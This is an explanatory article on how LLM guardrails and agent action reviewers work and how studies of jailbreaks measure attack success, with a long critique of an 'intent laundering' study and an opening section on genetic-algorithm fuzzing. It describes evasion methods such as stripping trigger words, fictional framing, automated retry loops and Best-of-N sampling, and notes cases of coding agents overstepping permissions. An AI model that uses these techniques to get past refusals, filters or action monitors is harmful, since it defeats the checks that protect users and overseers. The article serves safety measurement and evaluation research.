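# Four ways of defeating LLM guardrails: reworded intent, automated rephrasing, long conversations and reasoning-cost denial of service

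## How LLM guardrails work and how their failures are counted

A guardrail is any mechanism that stops a large language model (LLM) from giving disallowed output or taking disallowed actions. Companies that run chat assistants and coding agents rely on guardrails to keep their models from explaining how to make a weapon, leaking a customer's data or deleting a database without being asked. Some guardrails are behaviors the model learned in training. Others are separate programs that inspect the input, the output, or each action before it runs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails should prevent.

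Between late 2025 and mid-2026, researchers published several studies on defeating guardrails by removing the alarming words from a request, generating many variants of it by machine, spreading it over a conversation, or making the safety check too slow to be usable. They usually report the results as one percentage, the attack success rate. The same percentage can mean quite different things in two studies, depending on which guardrail the attack got past and what the researchers counted as getting past it.

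### One message, several checks

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can see next week's sale prices because it also helps staff prepare the sale pages, and the shop's one rule for it is not to reveal those prices. A customer asks what the blue kettle will cost on Monday.

Her message goes first to an input filter. The crudest kind is a keyword rule, which checks whether the message contains a given string of characters. A rule against the phrase "sale price" blocks a customer who asks whether last month's receipt shows the right sale price, but lets the kettle question through because it doesn't contain the phrase. Cloud platforms offer such rules alongside more elaborate filters. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, for example, includes instructions for using a blocklist as a filter.

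Most content filters are classifiers, models that give a text a score or grade for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide covers one that accepts text and images. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a set of classifiers that grade violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, with the default cut-off at medium. A score blocks content only if someone sets a threshold for it. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, for example, sets the threshold for violence at 0.5. A developer can also request an answer and its moderation scores in a single call, but OpenAI warns that the model still generates normally and the application has to check the scores before showing anything. An application that skips this check will show users even the answers that were flagged.

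The scores come from labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers curate thousands of safe and unsafe texts under a written policy, and the classifier trains on the texts without receiving the policy. It has to infer the boundary from whatever the unsafe examples have in common. For the shop, that might be the house rule or equally the words "sale", "price" and "next week".

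If the filter lets the kettle question through, the model receives it together with the shop's instructions and the conversation so far. The guardrail at this point is refusal, meaning the model's trained tendency to decline certain requests. Developers train this by fine-tuning the model on sample answers and by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Suppose the shop added a few thousand examples of customers fishing for prices, each with a polite refusal. The model would still reply in ordinary text, either refusing or giving the price. A refusal has no score for the shop to adjust, and because models usually pick their words partly at random, the same question can get a refusal one time and the price the next. OpenAI trains its newer reasoning models on the safety policies themselves, so that they reason about the rule before they answer.

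An output filter then inspects the answer, usually with the same sort of classifier. Checking the answer is easier in one respect, because it either contains a kettle price or doesn't, however the customer phrased her question.

The filter at either end can be a reasoning guard, a language model that writes out an analysis before it allows or blocks a message or an action. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns its reasoning with a verdict. The shop could write its house rule in a sentence and change it later without retraining the model. But the reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists low, medium and high settings for how much the model reasons. For its own services, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth a closer look, and sometimes lets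 the reasoning guard finish after the user already has the answer. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the reasoning guard.

The shop's assistant may also email a customer or edit a product page. A system that takes actions like these is an agent, and guarding it means checking its actions as well as its words. The best-documented checks are in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both can ask the user for permission before a risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Each company therefore built a model that answers the requests in the user's place, and in August 2026 Anthropic made its version the default on most subscription plans.

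The two companies disagree about what that model should read. Anthropic's classifier gets only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Its engineers strip out the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a wrong decision, and web pages and file contents, where an outsider could have planted instructions. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore cannot tell whether the agent found a file name in a search result or made it up. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its reviewer gets the tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. More context helps the reviewer judge an unusual action, but it also gives an attacker more places to plant instructions.

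Either check returns a verdict with a reason, and a blocked agent then has to look for a safer route. Most actions never reach a check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox (the area where it may work freely). The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. Anthropic's check stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI's stops it after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. OpenAI's system reports timeouts separately from denials, which matters when an attacker tries to slow the check down.

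### Thresholds and false positives

A false positive is a harmless request that a guardrail blocks. Every classifier with a threshold trades false positives against missed attacks, and a small reduction in one can mean a large increase in the other. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them attempts to extract a sale price, and the input filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1.

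| Block messages scoring above | Attacks missed (of 100) | Harmless messages blocked (of 9,900) | Share of blocked messages that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 990 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 catches 15 more attacks and turns away 891 more honest customers. Because 99% of traffic is harmless, a false positive rate of 10% blocks far more harmless requests than attacks. A filter that blocks everything catches every attack, so a catch rate is of little use without the false positive rate beside it.

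Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives both rates for three unnamed cloud platforms. The team put the same language model behind all three, turned every safety filter to its strictest setting, and sent in 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts. The most permissive platform's input filter blocked one harmless prompt and 65 jailbreaks. The next blocked six harmless prompts and 112 jailbreaks. The strictest blocked 114 jailbreaks and 131 harmless prompts, 95 of which were mathematics questions. The testing ended before 10 March 2025, so the figures describe old versions of these products, but they show that two filters that catch nearly the same share of jailbreaks can differ greatly in how many harmless prompts they block.

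Anthropic's action check illustrates the trade-off between false positives and misses within a single product. A quick filter first answers "block" or "allow", with instructions to err on the side of blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, this filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and on a separate set of dangerous actions it missed 6.6%. Flagged actions then go to a slower step, in which the model reasons before deciding. Adding this step cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. It could not lower the miss rate because it reviews only flagged actions, so any dangerous action the filter allows is still missed.

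The 17% miss rate is uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. It missed about nine of them, which gives a conventional 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overstepping cases, but their cases were synthetic, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the two products.

### What an attack success rate counts

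Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that count as successful. It depends on the unit being counted and on who or what judges success, but researchers often leave one or both unstated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed the literature on jailbreaks and found that definitions of ASR were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the computation. They also point out that the name is misleading because most papers report the share of *goals* that an attacker reached, regardless of how many attacks each goal took.

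The difference between goals and attempts can be large. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a contractor, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several coding agents. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% of the 720 attempts succeeded, which is 42 attempts. Those 42 could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. Counted by scenario, the same result would be anything from 7% to 58%. (Anthropic commissioned the test, none of the attempts succeeded against its own three models in auto mode, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.)

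The choice of goals matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts under "political activities". Answering the other nine raises a model's measured ASR without necessarily breaking the policy.

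Then somebody has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so most studies use a judge model, a language model that reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. Judges make two kinds of error, and the expected ASR depends on both:

measured ASR = (share of real successes recognised × true ASR) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true ASR))

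Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the second, the two rates are 76% and 16%, and the measured ASR is 46%. A reader would conclude that the second system is much safer, though the only difference is how the judge handles its style of answering.

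*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges performed close to chance. One judge's accuracy on answers to undisguised requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another. Adjusting the threshold did not fix this. Another judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, on a measure of how well its scores separate harmful from harmless answers across all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Polling several judges did not help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

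The coin-flip result applies only to hard cases. The researchers sent an answer to human labellers only if another judge model had already flagged it as harmful, which removed all the easy refusals. The four judges were also not new models even at the time. The number of false alarms among the flagged answers is still relevant more broadly. By the paper's counts, humans found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless (the percentages printed beside those counts appear to be swapped).

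Even the human labels reflect a choice, because the labellers scored whether the model went along with the request and ignored whether its answer was accurate. If the shop's assistant made up a kettle price, they would count the attack as a success even though the attacker had learned nothing.

Finally, a failure rate depends on which layer the researchers attacked. In Unit 42's test, 58 of the 123 jailbreak prompts (47%) got past the most permissive platform's input filter, but the system as a whole did better because the model itself refused many of them. Those refusals also left the output filters little to catch, which explains why they made only two, one and zero blocks across the three platforms. Unit 42 adds that the output filters did let through some harmful answers that the model had failed to refuse. A study that tests a bare model measures only refusal, so its ASR does not measure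 how often attacks would succeed against a product that wraps the same model in filters.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The bracket is the chance that a single attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, that chance is about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A shop assistant that leaks the price once in a hundred tries will look safe to a tester who asks once, but a customer who uses a script to ask many times will probably get the price.

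Increasing the number of tries is therefore the easiest way to inflate an ASR, deliberately or not. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a well-known comparison that reported an ASR of 89% for one method, with 392 sampled answers per request, and 31% for another, with only one. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model with a reputation for caution. Asking the original question 50 times, with randomness set high, reached 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge.

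Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that collects 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled copies of a request and keeps the answer the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request rather than stopping at the first.

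The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. One reason is that requests differ. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of getting the shop's assistant to leak a price for half of the products, and no chance for the rest. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries per product now extract about 43% of the prices instead of 63%, and no number of tries extracts more than 50%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models these differences by drawing each request's chance of success from a beta distribution (a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1). The share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where a small α means that many requests are close to unbreakable. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many tries leaves about 40% of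 the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. Under the simple formula with *p* = 1%, going from 100 tries to 1,000 would leave practically none.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 tries, with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random scrambling did worse than a more sophisticated attack on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The ASR at one try is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed, and the ranking of two methods may hold only at the number of tries the researchers used.

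Attackers and defenders also react to earlier attempts. An attacker who rewrites each request in light of the last refusal raises *p* as the attempts go on. A provider that closes accounts cuts *k*, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because accounts were repeatedly suspended for submitting harmful queries. The stop rules on coding agents also cut *k*. If the shop's system shut down a session after three blocked attempts in a row, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have about a 3% chance per session, provided the system noticed every failure. He would need about 34 sessions to get back to 63%, so the protection depends on how well the shop can recognise him when he returns.

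## Intent laundering: removing the words that trigger a refusal

Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that models pass standard safety tests largely because the wording of the requests gives away their intent. For example, a customer who wants next week's prices could ask the shop's assistant to leak the secret price of the blue kettle before anyone finds out, or she could just ask what to budget for the kettle on Monday. They argue that the standard tests are full of requests like the first one. They had a language model rewrite the test requests without the alarming words and move them into invented settings. The models they tested had refused about 90% or more of the original requests, but answered between 79% and 88% of the rewritten ones, depending on the test set.

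Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells training data to AI developers. In *The AI safety illusion*, a post on the company's website, Golchin (2026) concludes that the field needs better benchmarks before anyone can credibly claim that models have become safer. Labelbox has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to look closely at how the study reached it.

### What is in the test sets

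Golchin and Wetter started with AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used lists of harmful requests that researchers send to a model to count how many it refuses. They first counted the most frequent words and two- and three-word phrases in the two lists combined. Many were what they call triggering cues, which are words or phrases whose openly negative meaning prompts a refusal. Some cues are alarming wherever they appear, while others consist of ordinary words that become suspicious only in a particular request. In the shop, "leak" would be alarming anywhere, but "before anyone finds out" would depend on the request, because it could also refer to a surprise party.

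They then measured how many requests in each list were near-duplicates. A small language model converted each request into numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers scored the similarity of every pair on a scale where 1 means identical. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates. At 0.85, they made up 16% of its requests, compared with 3.5% of the matching mathematics sample.

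Word problems about apples, trains and wages will naturally differ more than short commands about a limited number of crimes, so school mathematics is not an ideal baseline. But the duplication in AdvBench matters whatever the baseline. When Golchin and Wetter merged requests with a similarity above 0.9, the list shrank from 520 to 207. According to Golchin's post, over 70% of AdvBench is above that threshold, so some 364 requests come down to roughly 50 distinct ones. A model that has learned to refuse one much-repeated request gets credit for it many times. Many researchers test only a small random sample to save money, and they may be testing a handful of requests in slightly different words.

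The claim that real attackers avoid triggering cues has the least support. Golchin and Wetter consider it obvious that even a barely competent attacker would not incriminate himself by using them, but they do not compare the lists with a sample of real attacks. The claim is plausible for someone who has already been refused once, but less clear for the many people who simply type what they want.

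Researchers who compare jailbreaks generally use the items on these lists as goals, which each jailbreak then disguises in its own way, so it doesn't matter that no attacker would use the original blunt wording. The criticism applies to anyone who sends the items unaltered and reports the refusal rate as a measure of how safe the model is.

### Neutral words, an invented setting and another try

Intent laundering is Golchin and Wetter's term for rewriting a harmful request to remove the cues that trigger a refusal, while keeping its aim and details. It combines two changes.

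The first is neutral wording. Instead of asking the assistant to leak a secret sale price, the customer asks what figure the kettle's label will show on Monday. She still specifies the product, the day and the number she wants, but leaves out the words that mark the request as one the shop would object to. A content filter that learned the house rule from examples full of "secret" and "leak" then has far fewer cues to recognize the request by, and so does a model that learned to refuse from similar examples.

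The second is a fictional setting. The customer asks for a scene in which a clerk at an imaginary shop with the same catalogue writes out Monday's labels. The request is no longer about the real shop, but she gains something only if the price in the scene is the real one. If the assistant makes up a number, the attack has failed even though the assistant didn't refuse. Most requests in the test sets ask for a method rather than a secret fact, and a method is easier to recover from fiction because the reader only has to change the names back.

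Golchin and Wetter rewrote a few requests by hand and gave them as examples to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which rewrote the rest. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote down the harmful aim of each original request. GPT-5.1, which also served as the judge model, then graded each answer in two separate passes, once for how unsafe it was in relation to that aim and once for how practical its details would be in the real world. Both grades had five levels, and the top three counted as unsafe or practical. An attack succeeded only if the answer was both, so the made-up kettle price would fail.

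When an attack failed, the rewriter received all the failed versions of that request and wrote a new one. If the model refused, the next version can move further away from whatever prompted the refusal, and if the answer was too vague to be useful, the next version can ask for more detail. This retry loop needs only black-box access, meaning the attacker sees the model's answers but not its internal workings.

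### The results

Golchin and Wetter published the study in February 2026 and revised it in April. The revised version covers ten models and adds a third test set, StrongREJECT. The table gives the average ASR across models, with one attempt per request.

| Test set | Requests | ASR, original wording | ASR, after one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
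| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

On AdvBench, the number of requests the average model answered rose from about eight to about 181. With retries, the success rate rose to between 90% and 100%, depending on the model and test set. The method also worked on StrongREJECT, whose requests played no part in designing it because the hand-made examples came from the other two lists.

The February version, which covered seven models and two test sets, gave different figures. On AdvBench, the average rate was 5.38% with the original wording and 86.79% after one rewrite. The HarmBench averages were 13.79% and 79.83%, and retries raised the rates to between 90% and 98.55%. Golchin's post rounds these earlier figures. The conclusions are the same in both versions.

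In the February results, how often a model refused the original HarmBench requests did not help predict how often it would refuse the disguised versions, which may be the best evidence against the usual way of reading these test sets. GPT-4o answered one of the 200 original requests, the fewest of the seven models, but after one rewrite it answered 178, the most. A fast version of xAI's Grok 4 answered 72 of the originals, by far the most, but 160 after rewriting, almost exactly the average.

 

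Most of the increase in ASR came from the first rewrite. In the February version, two further rewrites on AdvBench raised the average ASR from 86.79% to 95.79%, and four more on HarmBench raised it from 79.83% to 91.64%. Retries inflate an ASR, so the rates after one rewrite are the fairer comparison with the original requests, which got one attempt each.

### How far to trust the judge

Three human experts checked GPT-5.1's grades on 100 randomly chosen answers. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts on 90% of the answers for safety (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%) and 94% for practicality (89% to 98%). Any two experts agreed with each other less often, averaging 82% for safety and 77.33% for practicality. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the judge is a reliable stand-in for human experts.

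That comparison favors the judge, because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one other person. With three raters, an average agreement of 82% between pairs means that all three agreed on 73 answers and split two to one on the other 27. The average expert therefore sided with the majority 91% of the time. The same calculation gives 89% for practicality. The judge did about as well as a human expert, but not clearly better.

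More seriously, the paper gives no separate rates for the judge's two kinds of error. Golchin and Wetter left out the usual statistic that corrects for chance agreement because one category was much more common than the other. But if, say, 87 of the 100 answers were unsafe, a judge that marked every answer unsafe would have agreed with the experts 87% of the time. So 90% agreement is weak evidence that the judge can recognise safe answers.

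Even so, judge error can't explain the main result. If all ten disagreements on safety were false alarms and the sample was typical of the rewritten requests, the success rate on AdvBench after one rewrite would fall from about 88% to about 78%, which is still roughly 20 times the original rate.

The judge also graded answers differently before and after the rewrite. It graded answers to the original requests only for safety, not practicality. If anything, this makes the gap look smaller, since adding a practicality test could only have lowered the starting rate. The test would have made little difference, because in the February version about 98% to 99% of the unsafe answers to first rewrites also passed it. The other difference could inflate the success rate after the rewrite. When grading answers to rewritten requests, the judge was also given the original harmful aim, which may have led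 it to classify a mere story as instructions for a crime.

The human experts were least sure about practicality. They split on 34 of the 100 answers, and nobody tested whether the advice would work. The paper describes two sample answers, one from Gemini 3 Pro on spreading disinformation and one from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on running a workshop for stolen cars. The judge gave both the highest grade for harm and for practicality. Going by the paper's descriptions, both answers are mostly about organisation, and much of that would be familiar to a reader of crime reporting. A success in this study means that the model gave a relevant and detailed answer it should arguably have withheld, not that the answer made a crime easier than publicly available information would have.

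### The words or the story?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on triggering cues. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cues, because every rewrite changes the setting as well as the words. Fictional framing was a well-known jailbreak long before this study, and it might have produced much of the rise even if the wording had stayed the same.

Separating the effect of the wording from the effect of the story would take four versions of each request. For the kettle, these would be a blunt question about the real shop, a neutral question about the real shop, a blunt question inside a story, and a neutral question inside a story. Golchin and Wetter tested the first and the last. If the second worked nearly as well as the last, the wording would be responsible, and if the third did, the story would be. The paper contains no such ablation (a test that removes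 one component at a time), and sorting the rewriter's existing output can't provide one, because its instructions required an invented or abstract setting every time.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes part of the missing experiment, a control condition in which a model must rephrase a harmful request as an ordinary chat message without fiction, role-play or excuses. Applying the same control to intent laundering would show what rewording achieves by itself, if the rephrasing also removed the cues.

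*Say It Differently* (2025) offers evidence that framing matters. The paper tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 restated incoming requests in a neutral style before the target model saw them. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, this cut the success rate of stylistically altered HarmBench requests from 19.5% to 5.5%, and on another set from 60.9% to 7%. If neutral language were enough to get past a refusal, these rates should have gone up. However, the restatement removed manipulative framing without trying to hide anything, so the neutrally styled requests may still have contained the alarming words or made their aim plainer.

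In an ablation of another attack, surface wording also had a small effect. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner with requests written in dialects and older forms of language, including classical Chinese.

In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026), the change of language alone succeeded on at most 8% of requests. When an automated search chose among persuasion or framing strategies, success rose to 98–100%, whichever set of strategies it used. Each condition had only 50 requests, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Search can't explain Golchin and Wetter's main figures, since their first rewrite didn't use it. But the ablation does show that a striking change in how a request looks may contribute very little to the attack's success.

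Grammar may matter too. *Mood Matters* (2026) finds that refusal depends partly on whether a request is phrased as a command, and it identifies a feature inside the model that tracks this. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse harmful requests that were not commands, and suppressing it made the model refuse fewer harmful commands. The test sets consist mostly of commands. A rewrite that turns "tell me the price" into a description of a clerk at work removes the command along with the alarming words, but Golchin and Wetter's design would attribute the whole effect to the words.

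*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) models a prompt as a goal combined with a framing, which gives one way to describe what all these rewrites have in common. The goal determines the task, and so what is at stake in answering or declining. The framing changes how much weight the model gives to each consideration. On this account, a jailbreak succeeds when a new framing changes the decision while the goal stays the same. As a defence, the paper proposes separating the goal from the framing inside the model and looking for suspicious framings. Alarming words, commands and fictional settings are all parts of the framing. Intent laundering shows that framing as a whole has a very large effect on refusal, but it doesn't show which parts are responsible.

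Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) come closest to an independent version of Golchin and Wetter's study. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, they rewrite harmful tasks from AILuminate, a test set by the industry consortium MLCommons, in styles borrowed from the humanities while keeping the aim. The benchmark extends earlier work on jailbreaks written as poems and tales. Both studies test whether models still refuse when a request no longer looks like a familiar harmful prompt, but literary rewriting adds a frame as well as changing the words.

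The idea that laundering preserves intent is also difficult because the intent belongs to the person asking, and the model sees only the text. Once the customer asks for a scene about a clerk writing labels, an honest customer who wanted a story set in a shop could have sent the same message, and a model that refused one would refuse both. Golchin and Wetter did not test how often models answer harmless requests with similar settings, or how often a human reader would spot the hidden aim, so some of the 79% to 88% may reflect a decision to tolerate fiction rather than a failure to understand it. That is less of an excuse when the answer contains usable instructions, since the model can check what it is about to write whatever the customer's motives are.

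### Harmless requests with alarming words

If models react more to words than to aims, they should also refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. This error is easier to test for, because researchers can keep the alarming words and change only the purpose.

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known test of this kind. It has 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. A version for a shop would include a customer asking how to stop her own shopping list from leaking to other users. A model that refuses her has reacted to the word "leak" and missed that she wants to prevent one.

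*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) used a model to write a harmless counterpart for each of 150 harmful queries, keeping the sensitive vocabulary but changing the purpose to something like education or defensive programming. A model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method refused almost as many of the harmless queries (94.67%) as the harmful ones (98.67%).

This is stronger evidence about the effect of words than anything in the laundering study, but it covers only one training recipe, which the researchers used as a baseline for a method they were proposing. Commercial assistants probably refuse far fewer than 95% of such requests, since one that refused that many would soon lose its users. A model wrote the harmless partners, and some may have been borderline.

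*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* goes in the other direction and adds an alarming word to an innocent request.

*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tests whether models protect children because they notice that a child is involved or because they notice alarming words. The researchers took requests for media recommendations that included the context of a child and replaced a single phrase with a word such as "explicit", using 75 requests in each condition for each word. The models' behaviour changed significantly, and the researchers judge that for most models child safety depends substantially on such cues. They also traced the effect to the early layers of the network, which suggests that the model reacts to the word before it has taken in much of the context. The change in behaviour is partly appropriate, because asking for an explicit film is a different request from asking for a good one. It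 is more worrying that, without the word, the child's presence often did not prompt enough caution.

Cues at the start of the answer can matter as much as cues in the question. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used XSTest to test the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, before any safety training. When its answer started with an apology, the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike. When its answer started with a word of agreement, it gave harmful answers to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one version of the word and 0.2% with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. This is not intent laundering, because an ordinary customer usually cannot write the start of the assistant's reply, but it shows that a very small change in text can switch a model between refusing and answering.

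*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models still tended to refuse harmful training requests after researchers removed the harmful language. If the shop trained its assistant to refuse "tell me the secret sale price of the blue kettle so I can warn your competitors", the assistant might also refuse a customer who asks for the kettle's current price. When the researchers rephrased the harmless remainder, models refused it less often the further their internal representation of it moved from that of the original training request.

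The result fits a broader explanation, that a model refuses requests resembling those it learned to refuse, and alarming words are only one source of resemblance. If refusals depended only on alarming words, removing those words should have ended the refusals. The broader explanation also fits the laundering study, because neutral words make a request somewhat less like the training examples and an imaginary world makes it much less like them. It predicts that a blunt request inside a sufficiently strange story would often succeed too, which is one of the two versions that Golchin and Wetter left out.

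If refusals depended only on a list of words, developers could add neutrally worded examples to the training data and expect refusals to hold. *Mood Matters* reports that more varied sentence forms in the training data substantially reduced the model's dependence on commands. Its researchers take this as evidence that the fault lies in the data, but they doubt that anyone can build a dataset without accidental patterns. If they are right, each round of training would leave some other feature for an attacker to remove.

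### Newer models and fuller defences

Golchin and Wetter tested models with little or no reasoning. In the February version, they ran Gemini 3 Pro at its low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its standard mode and Grok 4 in a non-reasoning version. They argued that the task does not need advanced reasoning and that the underlying model is the same at every setting. But some developers train their models to reason about the safety rules before answering, so turning reasoning down may switch off part of the guardrail. Cisco found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when reasoning was enabled, by 44.83 percentage points. That result covers a single model and a different kind of attack, but such a large drop makes it hard to assume that reasoning is irrelevant.

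The study also tested the models without a separate content filter, so its results measure refusal alone. An input filter might have missed the laundered requests for the same reasons the models did. An output filter could have caught Monday's price even inside a short story, but it would have been less likely to catch a method described in invented terms.

A model can score well on a standard test set and still comply with harmful requests that nobody has laundered. In the February version, Gemini 3 Pro answered only four of the 207 original AdvBench requests. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model, without a jailbreak, complied with almost any request to persuade someone on subjects such as radicalization. GPT and Claude models almost never did. The finding supports Golchin and Wetter's view that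 the test sets overstate safety, but it fits poorly with their explanation, since an openly extreme subject was not enough to make Gemini refuse.

No independent team appears to have repeated the laundering experiment on the models of late 2026. The nearest comparison is *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tests three much newer Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. In its most successful attack, a model repeatedly rewrites each request and keeps the most promising versions, similar to how the retry loop uses failed attempts to improve later ones. This attack succeeded on 8.8% of requests against Fable 5.1, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

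Those rates are about a tenth of Golchin and Wetter's. The newer models may be one reason, but the studies also used different attacks, requests and scoring. The red-team study counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, confirmed it, whereas Golchin and Wetter used one judge. The red-team researchers warn that the low percentages don't mean the models are safe, since the three models together still produced 3,217 confirmed harmful answers with no human expert guiding the attack.

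Golchin and Wetter write that they shared their findings with the affected providers and worked with them on improvements. They do not name the providers or describe the changes, so if a current model resists laundered requests, an outsider cannot tell whether its developer fixed the general weakness or trained it on this particular kind of rewrite. Testing a current model, with reasoning on, on the four versions of each request and a matching set of harmless stories would do much to answer that.

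## Genetic-algorithm fuzzing: automated rephrasing against refusals and content filters

Golchin and Wetter's rewriter was a capable language model that read every failed version of a request before writing the next. A much simpler program can produce variants by altering the text at random. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken* reported a test of this approach on three models that answer questions and one standalone content filter. The answering models gave harmful answers to between 1% and 90% of the variants, depending on the model and the subject. The filter labelled 97% to 99% of the variants benign.

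Unit 42 concludes that the filter was the weakest of the four. That conclusion is broader than the results support, because a filter and an answering model fail in different ways, and Unit 42 doesn't describe checking whether the rephrased prompts still asked for anything harmful.

### Fuzzing and genetic algorithms

Fuzzing means testing a system with many machine-generated variants of an input. Software engineers use it to find bugs without having to guess where they are. For example, a fuzzer might feed an image viewer thousands of malformed files and record which ones crash it. Most purely random files are useless for this, because the viewer rejects anything that doesn't look like an image. Modern fuzzers therefore use feedback. If a file makes the viewer run code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further.

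A genetic algorithm is one way of using such feedback. It is a search that repeatedly alters candidates and keeps those that score best. Suppose someone uses one to get Monday's kettle price out of the shop's assistant:

1. **Population.** The program starts with 20 differently worded questions about the kettle.
2. **Scoring.** It sends them all to the assistant and scores the replies. A flat refusal gets nothing, a hint that the kettle will be in the sale gets a few points, and the price gets full marks.
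3. **Alteration.** It drops the questions that scored worst, makes small random changes to the others, and joins parts of two good ones (known as crossover) until it has 20 again.
4. **Stopping.** It repeats the scoring and alteration until a reply contains the price or it reaches a set number of rounds.

Most random changes make a question worse, so the search depends on the score to find the few that help. If the assistant gives the same refusal to every version, they all score zero and the search becomes random. This is a bigger problem with a language model than with an image viewer. An attacker with black-box access can't see which parts of the model a question reached, so he has to find signs of partial success in the wording of the replies.

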